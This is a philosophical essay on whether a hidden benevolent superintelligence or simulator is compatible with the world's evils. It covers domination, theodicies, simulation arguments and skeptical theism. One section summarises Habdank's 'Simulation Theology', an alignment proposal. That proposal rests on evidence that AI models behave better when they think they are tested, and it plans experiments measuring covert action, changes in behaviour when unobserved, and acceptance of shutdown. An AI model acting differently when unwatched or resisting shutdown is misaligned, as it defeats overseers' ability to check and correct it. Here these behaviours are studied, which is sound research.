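In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that if we were lucky, the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind the owners were. He relies on the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known modern defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to consider the interests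 and opinions of the people affected.

A horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. Free citizens can challenge what their government does and, if all else fails, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Pettit's informal check, the "eyeball test", is whether people can look each other in the eye as equals. Sparrow thinks we could not do this with a superintelligence and would have a strong incentive to spend our time trying to please it.

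Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere, so a ruler that can redirect most large events on Earth dominates us even if it never does so. Letting the baby die would therefore make nobody freer, although concern about domination, like Darklight's worry about flattery and dependence, may seem to give a benevolent mind a reason to keep its distance. A ruler that accepted Pettit's view would give up control, and would then no longer be the ruler that the argument is about. If it kept control, it would give us some way to contest its decisions. We could not contest the decisions of a ruler we had never heard of, so concern about domination is a reason against ruling in secret.

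A defender could still claim that actual interference makes domination worse. This is plausible when someone interferes with a choice, but an infection and an earthquake are not choices. The murder is a choice, but the killer exercises over his neighbour the kind of power Pettit objects to, and republicans want a state partly to protect people from one another.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow by applying the same argument to God. God could also interfere at will, nobody could remove him from power, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone convinced by Sparrow should therefore hope there is no God. Luck avoids this conclusion by denying that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. A friendly AI would have to let us do this if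 it could never act against our interests. Luck thinks it would be better to have an AI that could act against them and would stop us, even though it dominated us.

Luck thinks we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have under a power that steps in only when doing so is right. In his example, it would be wrong to stop a mother scolding her child slightly too harshly, but clearly right to stop her burning the child with a cigarette. He is not confident that a real superintelligence would rule this way. If it did, it would allow a great deal of scolding but stop parents from burning their children.

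### What a just ruler would prevent

James Sterba, a political philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, draws the line in a similar place and bases an argument on it. He became an atheist when he applied ethics and political philosophy to the problem of evil. He compares a good God to a just state, which does not police people's thoughts and tolerates many small wrongs for the sake of liberty, but does its best to stop murder and torture.

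Sterba proposes three requirements. Leaving out some qualifications, they are:

1. Prevent the significant, and especially the horrendous, consequences of immoral actions whenever you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights.
2. Do not permit such consequences simply to provide people with goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
3. Do not permit such consequences to provide goods that nobody has a right to, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing them.

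The second requirement is aimed at theodicies like Hick's. A rape creates an opportunity to console the victim, which is good, but any decent person with that opportunity would prefer that the rape had not happened. The third deals with goods, such as an especially fine character, that a ruler could give people in some other way. Sterba thinks all three are undemanding enough for both believers and atheists to accept, whether or not they judge actions by their results. He concludes that no all-powerful, good God exists, because such a God would meet these requirements, yet horrendous consequences are all around us.

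Sterba's argument is about an all-powerful being, which never has to allow one harm to prevent another. A superintelligence might sometimes have to, as we do. Sterba gives the example of someone who can save five people from being robbed and assaulted only by leaving two others, farther away, to the same fate. This limit does little to excuse a superintelligence for not helping, because the first requirement covers only what it can easily do, and it could easily trip a man on the stairs. When readers raised the possibility of a limited god, Sterba answered that such a god would have to be either very weak or very immoral, as the history of smallpox also suggests.

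Another philosopher, William Hasker, objects that Sterba's God would be running a moral kindergarten, where we squabble over toys and an adult steps in before anyone gets badly hurt. Bystanders might also stop helping if a ruler reliably prevented the worst harms.

Sterba's answer is that God could follow a policy of partial rescue. Suppose you see kidnappers dragging a small boy towards a car. If you try to stop them and your effort falls short, God makes up the difference. If you stand and watch, they drive off with the boy, and many miles away a police patrol stops them for a broken tail light and finds him terrified but alive. You could have spared him that terror, so your choice still matters a great deal. Sterba thinks God ought to prevent the terror too, and he offers the policy only to show that people's choices could still matter in a world without horrors.

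A superintelligence that ruled in secret could arrange for a kidnapper's tail light to break so that police pulled him over, and nobody would suspect anything about one such stop. But if it intervened like this to save every kidnapped child, no kidnapper would ever kill a child, and it would be hard not to notice.

The philosopher Janusz Salamon offers the only reason that calls for complete abstention. He suggests that God has given humanity collective sovereignty over its world, and that we have it only if God prevents no evil at all. A superintelligence that held this view would leave human history much as we find it. Sterba replies that a murderer and his victim are not exercising sovereignty together, since the murderer is using his freedom to destroy the victim's. Salamon seems to see the difficulty, because he adds that God will reward innocent victims after death.

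Withholding help is also a strange way to respect our sovereignty. Countries accept foreign aid and remain sovereign, though aid they could not refuse would compromise their sovereignty. A superintelligence that respected our right to govern ourselves could offer help and let us decide whether to accept it. If it stayed hidden, it would be refusing help on our behalf, even though people have prayed for help throughout recorded history.

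### Van Inwagen's arbitrary line

Sterba's line between horrendous evils and lesser ones is blurred, and van Inwagen has an argument, originally directed at Rowe, that makes use of this. In his story, early human beings turned away from God, and God wants them back. They have to return freely, and they won't unless they see that life without him is hideous. If God cancelled all the horrors, he would be like a doctor who gives a patient a painkiller for angina, knowing that without the pain she will never stop smoking.

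God must therefore leave many horrors in place, but no particular one is essential. If he had prevented one more murder, people would still have known that they lived in a terrible world. The same is true of the next murder, and of the one after that. He has to stop preventing horrors at some point, and wherever he stops, he will permit some that he could have prevented without loss to his purpose.

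Van Inwagen compares this to a prison sentence. Blodgett is serving ten years for assault and asks to go home a day early. Ten years less a day deters assault as well as ten years, so his last day seems to do no good. If the authorities accept this reasoning, they must also accept it for the day before, and so on until Blodgett serves no time at all. The sensible conclusion is that a legislature may set a length for the sentence even though nothing makes that exact length right.

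Kraay (2014), in *Peter van Inwagen on Gratuitous Evil*, states the underlying claim that for any amount of evil that suffices for God's purposes, some lesser amount would serve them equally well. Van Inwagen's analogies are the number of raindrops a country needs to be fertile for a century and the height that makes a prophet impressively tall. *Vagueness and the Problem of Evil* links this reasoning to the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap.

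Some critics argue that there is a least amount. They say that below a certain point, creatures cannot feel the difference between one pain and a slightly smaller one, so pain cannot keep shrinking forever. Kraay finds some force in the reply that God could have made creatures sensitive to ever finer differences.

But the argument from evil doesn't need an exact minimum. A legislature need not explain why it chose ten years and not ten years less a day, but it could not defend a ten-year sentence for stealing a loaf of bread by pointing out that no exact sentence is correct. Most commentators on van Inwagen respond along these lines. Kraay fairly observes that this response concedes van Inwagen's point and replaces the original argument about pointless evil with a new one about excessive evil.

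This concession does not help the superintelligence's case. Someone who says that a benevolent ruler would leave the world as it is has to claim that the actual amount of evil is close to what the ruler's purposes require. The blurred boundary does not show that, and the end of smallpox by 1980 is evidence against it. Either the world since then has had too little horror for the ruler's purposes, or the world before then had hundreds of millions more deaths than those purposes required. A difference that large cannot be explained by the arbitrariness of drawing a line.

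Van Inwagen also says that God already shields us from a great deal, and that without this protection every human society would be at least as bad as Nazi Germany. A defender of the superintelligence could say the same of it. But Nazi Germany did exist, and people would still have believed the world was a terrible place without it.

Kraay raises a different objection, that van Inwagen relies on God's being willing to settle for a good enough result and gives too little reason to think a perfect being would. A finite mind could more easily justify settling, because it has other things to do and might sensibly stop looking for improvements. But that would not explain why it left wars and epidemics alone, since they are easy to find.

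In van Inwagen's story, God lets us suffer so that we will turn to him. A superintelligence that hides its existence can hardly have that purpose. Van Inwagen also argues against hidden help by rewriting the parable of the Prodigal Son, who squanders his inheritance and comes home in disgrace. In the new version, the father secretly pays gamblers to lose to his son and prostitutes to give him money, and has agents follow him to keep him safe. The son never goes home, and he becomes a comic figure who thinks he is managing on his own.

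This is a fair criticism of rulers who delay drivers by five seconds, and most people would feel foolish if they learned they had lived like the son. But few would choose to die of an infection to avoid feeling foolish. The father could have helped his son openly instead.

### Two designs for a restrained superintelligence

Some people who think about building a superintelligence want it to do rather little for us. Their proposals are useful here because they work out what restraint would involve for a powerful and well-meaning mind without having to make the answer fit the world we live in.

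In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent. As a young man he took it for mere reverence for the past, and he was impressed to learn that its purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can plan around it. Judges provide a stable setting in which other people can improve their own lives, rather than trying to make the world perfect.

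Yudkowsky sees two dangers in help from a much stronger mind. The help might be so thorough that your choices no longer affect what happens to you. Or you might come to rely on it so completely that you stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Lying about the help would not solve this, because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants you to have at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. Your efforts make no difference to whether you reach a million, even though you seem to have earned nearly all of it, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole amount. Suppose it had instead given you a million dollars at the start and left you to earn your $999,750 on top. It would have given you far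 more, but on one of the two views Yudkowsky contrasts, it would have interfered less, because every dollar you earned would have made you a dollar richer.

This is the best reason in the literature for a superintelligence not to fine-tune individual lives. It is a reason against a hidden ruler who steers each driver past each crash, but it is also a reason to prefer large, general help to none. Yudkowsky's tentative solution is a world with better background rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and no further intervention by "meddling gods". People know that gravity has no exceptions, so instead of praying to it to spare their aeroplanes, they have learned to build aeroplanes that fly.

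A reader of *Free to Optimize* worried that any adequate rules would be so complicated that they would amount to an alien mind running the world. Yudkowsky answered that complicated things can still be predictable, as judges are to other humans, but he agreed that we could not predict meddling gods smarter than us.

He also puts limits on the value of doing things for oneself. If he were trying to cure cancer, he writes, he would not care whether he or the AI found the cure, as long as somebody did. So the baby lives, and the would-be murderer and the people in the city live under better rules, though he does not say what those rules would be.

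If a superintelligence had introduced such rules during recorded history, we would expect the records to show some kinds of death quickly becoming rare for no reason anyone could find. If the rules were in place before people existed, we would have no earlier period for comparison, and a defender could say that this already is the improved world. But the improved rules would then have to allow infections to kill infants, and it is hard to see whose freedom to plan that protects.

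The other proposal would have an artificial superintelligence (ASI) do even less. It comes from *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum post by a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The name refers to the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government does little besides protect people from violence and theft. The proposed AI would do something similar for whole countries. It would prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might take away its power to keep the peace, and leave nearly everything else to people.

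If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell the Russians that it had noticed their preparations and that the invasion would fail. If they invaded anyway, it would destroy their weapons without injuring anyone. The major powers would agree on the watchman's duties before anyone built it, and they could change those duties or retire it by consensus.

The watchman would do nothing about any of the three cases. The post says that states can deal with one-off murders, and infant illness and earthquakes are outside the watchman's duties. It does not argue that letting babies die is good for us, as a defender of the hidden ruler might hope. It keeps the watchman's job small so that rival governments will accept the watchman and nobody settles the shape of the future too early. People would have other powerful AI systems to help with medicine and everything else.

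Even so, anyone could tell a world with such a watchman from ours. The watchman would have stopped Hutu extremists from killing hundreds of thousands of Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994 and kept Russia's army from getting far into Ukraine in 2022. The killings and the invasion both happened, so no such watchman was at work in those years, though one could have arrived since. A secret watchman could not give warnings and would have to rely on sabotage that looked like bad luck, but after three or four invasions failed because of broken equipment, people would begin to suspect interference.

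## Whether a benevolent simulator would create a world like this one

A simulator, unlike a night-watchman AI, would control how germs and earthquakes work. The main reason to take simulators seriously is an argument that Nick Bostrom published in 2003 and Darklight borrowed. A civilisation with mature computer technology and an interest in its own past could simulate far more people who believe they live in our century than actually lived in it. Assuming that simulated people would be conscious, at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out or stall before they reach that stage, those that reach it run hardly any simulations of their ancestors, or most people with experiences like ours are in a simulation. In the third case, we probably are too.

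Bostrom's simulation argument doesn't settle whether we are simulated. The philosopher David Kyle Johnson (2012) credits Bostrom with an estimate of about 20 per cent. Johnson defends it by treating five outcomes as equally likely: people will one day create simulated worlds, or they will be stopped by technical limits, moral objections, boredom or self-destruction. A reader correctly objected that dividing up the outcomes differently would change the estimate. Johnson says 5 per cent would be enough for his purposes.

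Dainton thinks that if we live in a simulation, we can attribute the disease and suffering in our world to its designers, just as we attribute the violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* video games to theirs.

### Blaming the programmer

Dainton and Johnson both point out, in discussing God, that if our world is a simulation, its programmer is responsible for its earthquakes. That would make earthquakes more like murders, which the free-will defence explains better. A free being would have chosen to build a world with earthquakes, and God would have allowed that choice, as he allows murders.

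Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that theists who claim to know that God exists must conclude that someone else designed our universe, most likely a computer programmer. In a blog series on the paper, Johnson (2012) gives the example of Caleb, a man you know to be incapable of anything heinous. If strong evidence suggested that Caleb had killed a baby, you would conclude that someone else did it, not that killing babies was all right. Similarly, a theist who is certain that God is good, and who can see that natural disasters are terrible, should attribute them to another designer.

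Johnson expects theists to find this embarrassing. Dainton, who had suggested the idea in 2002, thinks they could accept it. He points out that the idea doesn't require conscious computers, because the simulators could have wired biological brains to a machine or built an artificial planet. He also thinks that natural evil greatly strengthens Bostrom's argument for anyone who is sure of God, because it gives them a strong reason to believe in simulators even if simulations would otherwise seem rare.

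Theists have blamed natural evil on free creatures before, usually on demons or on Adam and Eve. Defenders of the simulation version argue that it avoids serious problems with both explanations. Animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed to sin. The laws of nature show no sign of conflict, as Philo noticed, and they seem too precisely suited to life to be a botched compromise between angels and demons. Both facts are consistent with a programmer who wanted a universe like this one and succeeded in making it.

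None of this helps to defend a benevolent simulator. We can plausibly blame the programmer for the world's badness because he may be malicious or indifferent, or may not have realised that the people in his program would feel anything. If we were as certain of his goodness as Johnson's theist is of God's, we would have to blame someone else. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) draws the natural conclusion that, in a simulation, the world's badness would seem to reflect deliberate cruelty or callous disregard.

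Facal (2024), a doctoral student in philosophy, starts from the same evils as Dainton but argues in the opposite direction. Facal reasons that people have tended to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, so simulators would probably care about the beings they simulate. The evil we see therefore makes it less likely that we are in a simulation. Dainton and Facal can both be right because they make different assumptions. Dainton's theist is already certain that God exists and needs someone else to blame for evil. For someone without that certainty, evil is a reason to doubt that kind people are simulating us, but it doesn't change how likely careless or cruel simulators are.

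A reader of the Philosophy Bear essay similarly argued that a decent civilisation would refuse to run simulations like our world. Philosophy Bear replied that a few rogues could still create more simulated people than there are real ones. This answers the objection to the simulation hypothesis, but it implies that our simulator would be a rogue.

### A life worth living

The essay also defends the simulator. Philosophy Bear requires only that good people not cause substantial harm without sufficient justification. In an imaginary conversation, a simulated person complains to his simulator about his life. She asks whether he would prefer never to have existed, and he admits that he wouldn't. She explains that she is running the simulation to find something out and would lose her computing budget if she spent it on blissful lives, so the only alternative to his life was never existing.

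A benevolent simulator would create a world like this one only if her research required a world with suffering and she made sure that every life was worth living. Philosophy Bear also considers a weaker requirement, that the good outweighs the bad for humanity as a whole, but this would let her ruin some lives completely as long as others went well. A baby who dies of an infection at six weeks may have been ill for most of her life, so the simulator would owe an afterlife to her and to anyone else whose life on Earth was worse than nothing. A murdered man may not need an afterlife, because forty happy years could outweigh a terrible last ten minutes.

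A simulator isn't benevolent just because the people it creates would rather exist than not. Nobody would call a man a good father if he gave his son a happy childhood but broke the boy's arm on every birthday. This holds even if the son would still rather exist than not, and the father would have had no children if he couldn't do this.

Limited computing power would not justify harms that take no extra computing to remove. Dainton cites an estimate that childhood cancers kill about 80,000 children a year, and notes that elephants, which rarely get cancer, have twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have only one. A simulator who had already given elephants these extra copies could have tried something similar in people.

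The simulator might answer that she is reconstructing history and that any improvement would make the reconstruction inaccurate. This would explain cancer, smallpox and everything else, because an accurate reconstruction contains whatever the original contained. It even makes the prediction claim true. But this explanation depends only on her curiosity. A cruel historian would produce the same simulation as a kind one, and the kind one would have more reason not to run it.

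### Raising the dead

Philosophy Bear next suggests a better motive for the historian, which is to resurrect the dead. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov believed that the living have a duty to resurrect everyone who has ever died. A civilisation that took up this duty would have only fragments of information about most of the dead, so it might have to simulate an enormous number of possible lives to be sure of getting each person roughly right. If a personality with its memories can come only from living through a history, the simulators could not skip the bad parts.

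This theodicy needs an afterlife, since the simulator's aim is to bring people back permanently. It also assumes that there is no easier way to do this, and it requires the simulator to provide for the people created in failed attempts, who have suffered just as much.

This explanation accounts for the griefs and illnesses that shape someone's character better than it accounts for deaths. The murdered man's last minutes did nothing to form the person his family would want back, so the simulators could remove him just before the knife went in. The six-week-old baby had barely begun to develop a personality, and days of fever would add very little to it. Rowe's fawn has no obvious part in the project.

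If our smallpox is a copy, then real people once died of the original disease, when no benevolent simulator was reconstructing anything. The theory explains our epidemic as a copy of the original one, which it leaves unexplained. A thousand attempts at the same history would also mean a thousand epidemics.

### Consent

Perhaps we agreed to live in a simulation like this. Dainton describes a history lesson in the next century in which a child spends a few hours as an ordinary person of our time. During the lesson she has that person's apparent memories and none of her own, but afterwards she remembers the experience vividly. If we are all in such simulations, even a murder may do the victim no more lasting harm than a nightmare.

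Prior consent can justify our suffering only if each of us has another life outside the simulation, the person who signed up knew what was coming, and that person is the same one who now suffers. Philosophy Bear admits that the last condition raises awkward questions. It is strange to hold people to an agreement they don't remember and would reject if they saw it. Volunteers in medical experiments can normally withdraw, but a person trapped under a collapsed building has no way to leave the simulation.

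Consent is more plausible for adults than for the baby, since it is hard to see why anyone would volunteer to live for six weeks as an infant and then die. The fawn did not consent, unless someone chose to experience life as a fawn that is burned in a fire.

Philosophy Bear also offers a weaker version, in which the simulator relies on the fact that we *would* agree if we understood the whole situation. But whether we would agree depends on the simulator's reason for the evil. Informed people might well accept an excellent reason, but then that reason is the justification, and the defender still has to say what it is.

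### How much an afterlife helps

Most of these proposals depend on an afterlife. A simulator could provide one by saving a copy of each dying mind and running it again in a more pleasant place. In *Scientific and Philosophical Challenges to Theism* (2008), the physicist Don Page, a Christian, raises an unusual difficulty that bothers him.

If people have very long afterlives, then nearly all human experience takes place after death. In that case it is surprising that you find yourself having one of the few experiences that come before it. Let *p* be the probability you gave to an afterlife beforehand, and let *f* be the fraction of all experience that would come before death if there were one. Treating your present experience as a random draw from all experiences, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

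*pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*)

If you begin with even odds on an 8,000-year afterlife following an 80-year life, *f* is 1/101 and the probability of that afterlife falls to about 1 per cent. Page notes that even someone who began 99 per cent sure of an afterlife should end up only 50 per cent sure if it contains 98 times as much experience as the life before it. The probability of an infinite afterlife falls to zero for anyone who was not completely certain of it.

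The calculation is related to the disputed doomsday argument, which infers from our place among the early humans that there will probably not be many more. A fairly obvious weakness of the calculation is that everyone who reaches an afterlife has to live through the earlier part first, so nobody should be surprised to be living through it. Page himself looks for ways to avoid the conclusion. He suggests, for example, that later experiences might count for less and less, so that even infinitely many of them would add up to a finite total.

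A simulator who only wants to compensate people can avoid most of the problem by keeping the afterlife short. If the afterlife contained as much experience as the life before it, a probability of one in two would fall to one in three. But compensating people for harm does not justify it. A hospital that carelessly infects a patient should pay damages, but paying them does not show that it was right to infect the patient.

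### Every world better than nothing

The essay's remaining proposal relies less on an afterlife and comes closest to predicting a world like ours. It is based on what Philosophy Bear calls diversity utilitarianism, the view that a happy life counts for less if it closely resembles another. The total value of two quite different people's lives is the sum of their happiness, but if the two are identical in every respect, it may be only half that, or a little more. A simulator who held this view would want happy people who differed from one another rather than many copies of one ecstatic person.

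With enough computing power, a benevolent simulator might eventually create every sufficiently distinct person who could grow up in bliss. It could then stop or create people with mixed lives, which still contain more good than bad. Philosophy Bear imagines it continuing, and moving the new people to a pleasant afterlife when they die. On this account, we are among the people with mixed lives.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tells a version with God in his story *Answer to Job*. As Philosophy Bear summarises it, God first creates all the possible worlds that are completely good, then creates worlds with some evil in them. Page independently arrived at much the same view and considers it the best tentative solution to the problem of evil. In his view, God creates every universe whose existence is better than its nonexistence. Page compares this with how we judge people, saying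 that he has done wrong and hurt others but still thinks it better that he exists.

Page then raises an objection to his own solution. If God creates every universe that is more good than bad, a typical universe should be only somewhat more good than bad, which is roughly how our world strikes him morally. But elegance in the laws of physics is presumably also a good, so our laws should be only somewhat more elegant than ugly, yet to a physicist they look enormously elegant. It is odd that a creator would hold mathematics to a much higher standard than everything else.

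For a finite simulator there is also the question of whether it would ever get as far as us. Philosophy Bear takes from the philosopher David Chalmers the claim that a kilogram of matter could simulate 100 years of life for 10 billion people, and asks what a simulator could do with a galaxy of 1.5 trillion solar masses. The essay puts the galaxy at about 10⁴⁰ kg, which is too low by a factor of 300. The sun has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kg, so the sum should be:

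1.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10³⁰ kg = 3 × 10⁴² kg

3 × 10⁴² kg × 10¹⁰ lives per kg = 3 × 10⁵² lives

Running every kilogram once would give 3 × 10⁵² lives of a century each. Chalmers's figure is reasonable by the standards of physics. Dainton cites a calculation by Seth Lloyd that a kilogram of matter at ordinary temperatures could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second, and gives estimates of between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ for a human brain. Even on the higher estimate, a kilogram working at Lloyd's limit could simulate its 10 billion centuries of life about 3,000 times a second, not counting the computing needed for the people's surroundings.

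Philosophy Bear calls the problem of whether blissful lives would run out insoluble, since nobody knows how to measure diversity. A toy calculation suggests that they would not. Suppose a life contains 175 forks, or about one every seven months, such as which of two friends to make or which of two instruments to learn. If both branches of each fork are equally happy, there are 2¹⁷⁵, or about 5 × 10⁵², possible lives, which is more than the galaxy can hold.

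Two lives that differ at only one fork are nearly the same, so a simulator that valued diversity would want larger differences. Suppose each life has 1,000 forks, about one every five weeks, and any two lives must differ in at least a quarter of them. The simulator could pick one life, discard all those too similar to it, pick another from the remainder, and repeat until none were left. A standard result from the theory of error-correcting codes guarantees that this would select at least 10⁵⁶ lives. With 1,400 forks the number rises to about 10⁸⁰, more than the galaxy could run in a billion years at Lloyd's limit, using the higher brain estimate.

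The forks are invented, and real happiness may allow less variation. Still, the number of possible blissful people multiplies with every added difference, while computing power grows only in proportion to the matter and time available. A simulator with one galaxy would therefore probably not run out of blissful people to create. Its resources might be far larger than a galaxy, as Philosophy Bear says, but a defender who needs them to be nearly unlimited has abandoned the argument's starting assumption that the simulator is a finite mind.

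Our world would not come next either. After the last blissful life, the list would continue with lives that include one bad toothache, then lives that include two. A simulator working down the list would go through an immense number of worlds before it reached one with smallpox.

If it did reach ours, the defender can explain why the simulator leaves our evils alone by saying that a version of our history without smallpox would be a different world, which the simulator has already made. This is clever, but it doesn't justify leaving a patient untreated. A child with meningitis needs treatment just as much if an otherwise identical child in another simulation never caught it. A doctor could not justify withholding her antibiotics on the grounds that variety is good and she recovers in another simulation.

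### Raising creators

Cannon thinks his creator's project is worth the risk of evil because the chance to become a compassionate creator is the greatest good. He compares the creator's choice to that of parents, who bring children into a world certain to expose them to some evil, and to that of people trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would face the same risks. He suggests that if these human choices can be right, the creator's can be too.

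The comparison with parents fails because parents have limited power. They accept that their children may catch malaria because they cannot completely prevent it. If they could make a daughter immune, few would refuse on the grounds that she needed independence. Parents do eventually give their children more independence, but they begin in the teenage years rather than at six weeks old.

Many of those who suffer also have no chance of becoming creators. The baby died too soon, and no one thinks fawns become creators. Cannon defends only the risk of evil, but a simulator can see when evil actually occurs, and a good reason to take the risk is not a reason to let the evil continue.

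Cannon's case for expecting a creator to be compassionate is also shaky. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) replies to a talk in which Joshua Fox argued that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, citing our treatment of horses. Cannon answers that the animal rights movement is growing. He doubts that a civilisation could survive long enough to reach superintelligence without becoming more benevolent, and he wonders whether a mind too rigid to revise its goals would count as superintelligent.

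He says he is divided on the question, and agrees with Fox that engineers should not rely on benevolence emerging by itself. Even if he is right about survival, people could be kind to one another, or at least avoid destroying one another, without being kind to their creations. The animal rights movement itself developed in societies that kill billions of animals a year.

### Simulation Theology

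Cannon describes a creator that is raising successors, while Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, describes one that is training workers. Josef Habdank, an engineer at the technology company DXC, calls the idea Simulation Theology and presents it as a worldview to teach to AI systems, without claiming that it is true. He starts from evidence that AI models behave better when they believe someone is testing them, and asks what would happen if a model believed that someone was always watching.

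In this worldview, our universe is a simulation for training humanity, not the AI, much like the simulations engineers use to train software to control a robot. A "Higher-Level Optimizer" outside the simulation uses each human life as one training episode to improve a single network, which it will eventually use in its own world. Only people's free choices produce useful data, so an AI that killed, enslaved or manipulated people, or made them all alike, would spoil the training. The Optimizer might then end the simulation, which would also end the AI.

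Habdank thinks this would give an AI three reasons to behave well: humanity is what the world is for, the AI's own survival depends on humanity, and the AI cannot hide anything from the Optimizer. He expresses the deterrent as a formula. Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to the worldview and *q* the chance that a harmful plan would bring intervention or the end of the run. If the AI values the continuation of the run at *L* and would gain *G* from the plan, the plan is irrational whenever *pqL* > *G*. With *p* at 1 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent, that condition holds only if *L* is more than a thousand times *G*.

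The proposed experiment would compare nine versions of the same model. One gets the full theology and one gets no further training. Four others each get a single ingredient: an observer with no power to punish, a threat of shutdown, a fate tied to human welfare, or a plain statement that human flourishing matters. The last three get ordinary safety training, an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to good behaviour, or the theology's commitments as bare rules. Researchers would measure how much each version's behaviour changes when it thinks nobody is watching, how often it acts covertly, and whether it accepts being shut down. Habdank would start by giving existing models written instructions, and later fine-tune models, examine their internal workings and include the theology in their original training.

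Habdank had not trained the theology into any model, so there are no results yet. He says success would show only that the belief is useful, not that it is true.

As an account of evil, the theology gives the Optimizer a motive for hiding, which the superintelligence argument lacks. The Optimizer wants minds that will stay devoted to a task where nobody can reach them, so it has to train them without revealing itself. Habdank says that if the theology were true, human history would show that the Optimizer tolerates a good deal of harm. But it tolerates the harm because it wants data, and maintaining minds for their usefulness does not make it benevolent towards them.

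The baby's death is still a puzzle. A robot that falls over in its first second has learned something about its own movements, but the Optimizer learns almost nothing about a baby's choices from a fatal infection. Habdank also sees that an AI might conclude from the theology that suffering is useful, and so allow it or even cause it. He answers that no one inside the simulation can know what a hardship contributes, while anyone can see the harm, so the AI must never cause suffering or withhold help because the suffering might have training value. The Optimizer doesn't follow this rule, though it is a good one for an AI.

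### Leaving the worst suffering unfelt

Bostrom pointed out that a simulator need not compute the whole universe. It could leave out the inside of the Earth and simulate distant stars only roughly, adding detail only where someone might notice it was missing. A simulator could treat pain the same way. Nobody ever learns of Rowe's fawn, so a simulator could leave the fawn out or include its body without a mind. Philosophy Bear mentions a similar method for people, a "sparse simulation of the most miserable lives", as one way to guarantee that everyone's life is worth living.

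A superintelligence's benevolence is harder to defend if it is simulating our world. A ruler from elsewhere cannot replace a burning man with a screaming puppet that feels nothing, but a simulator might be able to, and could later return the man to his body with whatever memories the story required. If it wanted mixed lives, variety, a faithful history or a test of other people's compassion, it could have nearly all of that without the worst of the agony. A benevolent simulator would surely spare people that agony.

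A simulator may not always be able to imitate suffering without causing it. To imitate a woman with a long and painful illness well enough to convince her husband, a computer might have to run something so like her mind that it would feel the pain. That is much less plausible for a fawn suffering in an empty forest, or for the last minutes of someone dying alone, because there is no one to convince.

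A defender of the benevolent simulator could claim that it does spare us the worst, because nobody feels the most terrible suffering we see. Anyone who really believed this would have little reason to fetch morphine for a patient on a burns ward. An observer could not disprove the claim, since a puppet that felt nothing would beg for morphine as convincingly as a person, but a patient in agony knows that the simulator has not spared her.

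## Whether its reasons could be beyond human understanding

Because a superintelligence thinks better than people do, a defender can stop guessing at its reasons and say that it permits evils for a good reason that we can't work out. Religious thinkers have said this about God for centuries. Philosophers call the modern version skeptical theism, and Stephen Wykstra started the current debate about it with a 1984 paper.

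Skeptical theists claim that even if God exists, we should not expect to be able to predict his plans, and that this defeats or greatly weakens the argument from evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* points out that an atheist can accept both claims, because neither implies that God exists.

The disputed step is Rowe's inference from "we can find no good that required the fawn's agony" to "there probably was none". Wykstra called this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect usually too small to see.

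### When failing to see something is evidence

Failing to see something can be excellent evidence that it isn't there, but only if we would probably see it if it were. A man who looks round his kitchen and sees no horse can be sure there isn't one. But if a doctor drops a needle on the floor and then sees no germs on it, that gives him no reason to think it is germ-free, because it would look the same if it were covered in bacteria.

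Wykstra turned this difference into a general condition, which he called CORNEA (for "Condition Of ReasoNable Epistemic Access"). Roughly, when you don't see something, you may conclude that it is absent only if you can reasonably think you would probably have seen it had it been there. He argued that Rowe's inference fails this test. Compared with God, we are like babies, who can't see why their parents do what they do, so we would see no reason for the fawn's suffering even if God had one.

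The condition is too strict in its simplest form. If your child has slept through nap time at day care every day for three months, you can reasonably believe that she is asleep at nap time today. But you would have the same evidence if today were the exception. Wykstra later restated the condition in terms of probability to allow for such cases.

Probability also gives a more direct way to measure what a failed search shows. Let R be the hypothesis that there is no good reason for permitting some evil, and let F be the fact that people have looked hard for such a reason and found none. Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* (2003), point out that if there is no reason, nobody will find one, so P(F | R) = 1. Bayes' rule then becomes:

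P(R | F) = P(R) / P(F)

The failed search leaves the probability of R unchanged only if P(F) is exactly 1, meaning the search was certain to fail. Nobody could reasonably have been that sure, so the failure is at least weak evidence that there is no reason. Wykstra denied this in 1984 but later changed his mind.

People's failure to find a reason is stronger evidence that none exists if a reason would have been easy to find. Suppose you begin with even odds that a reason exists. If people would have had a 1 in 10 chance of finding an existing reason, their failure raises the probability that there is none from 50 to about 53 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent if the chance was 9 in 10.

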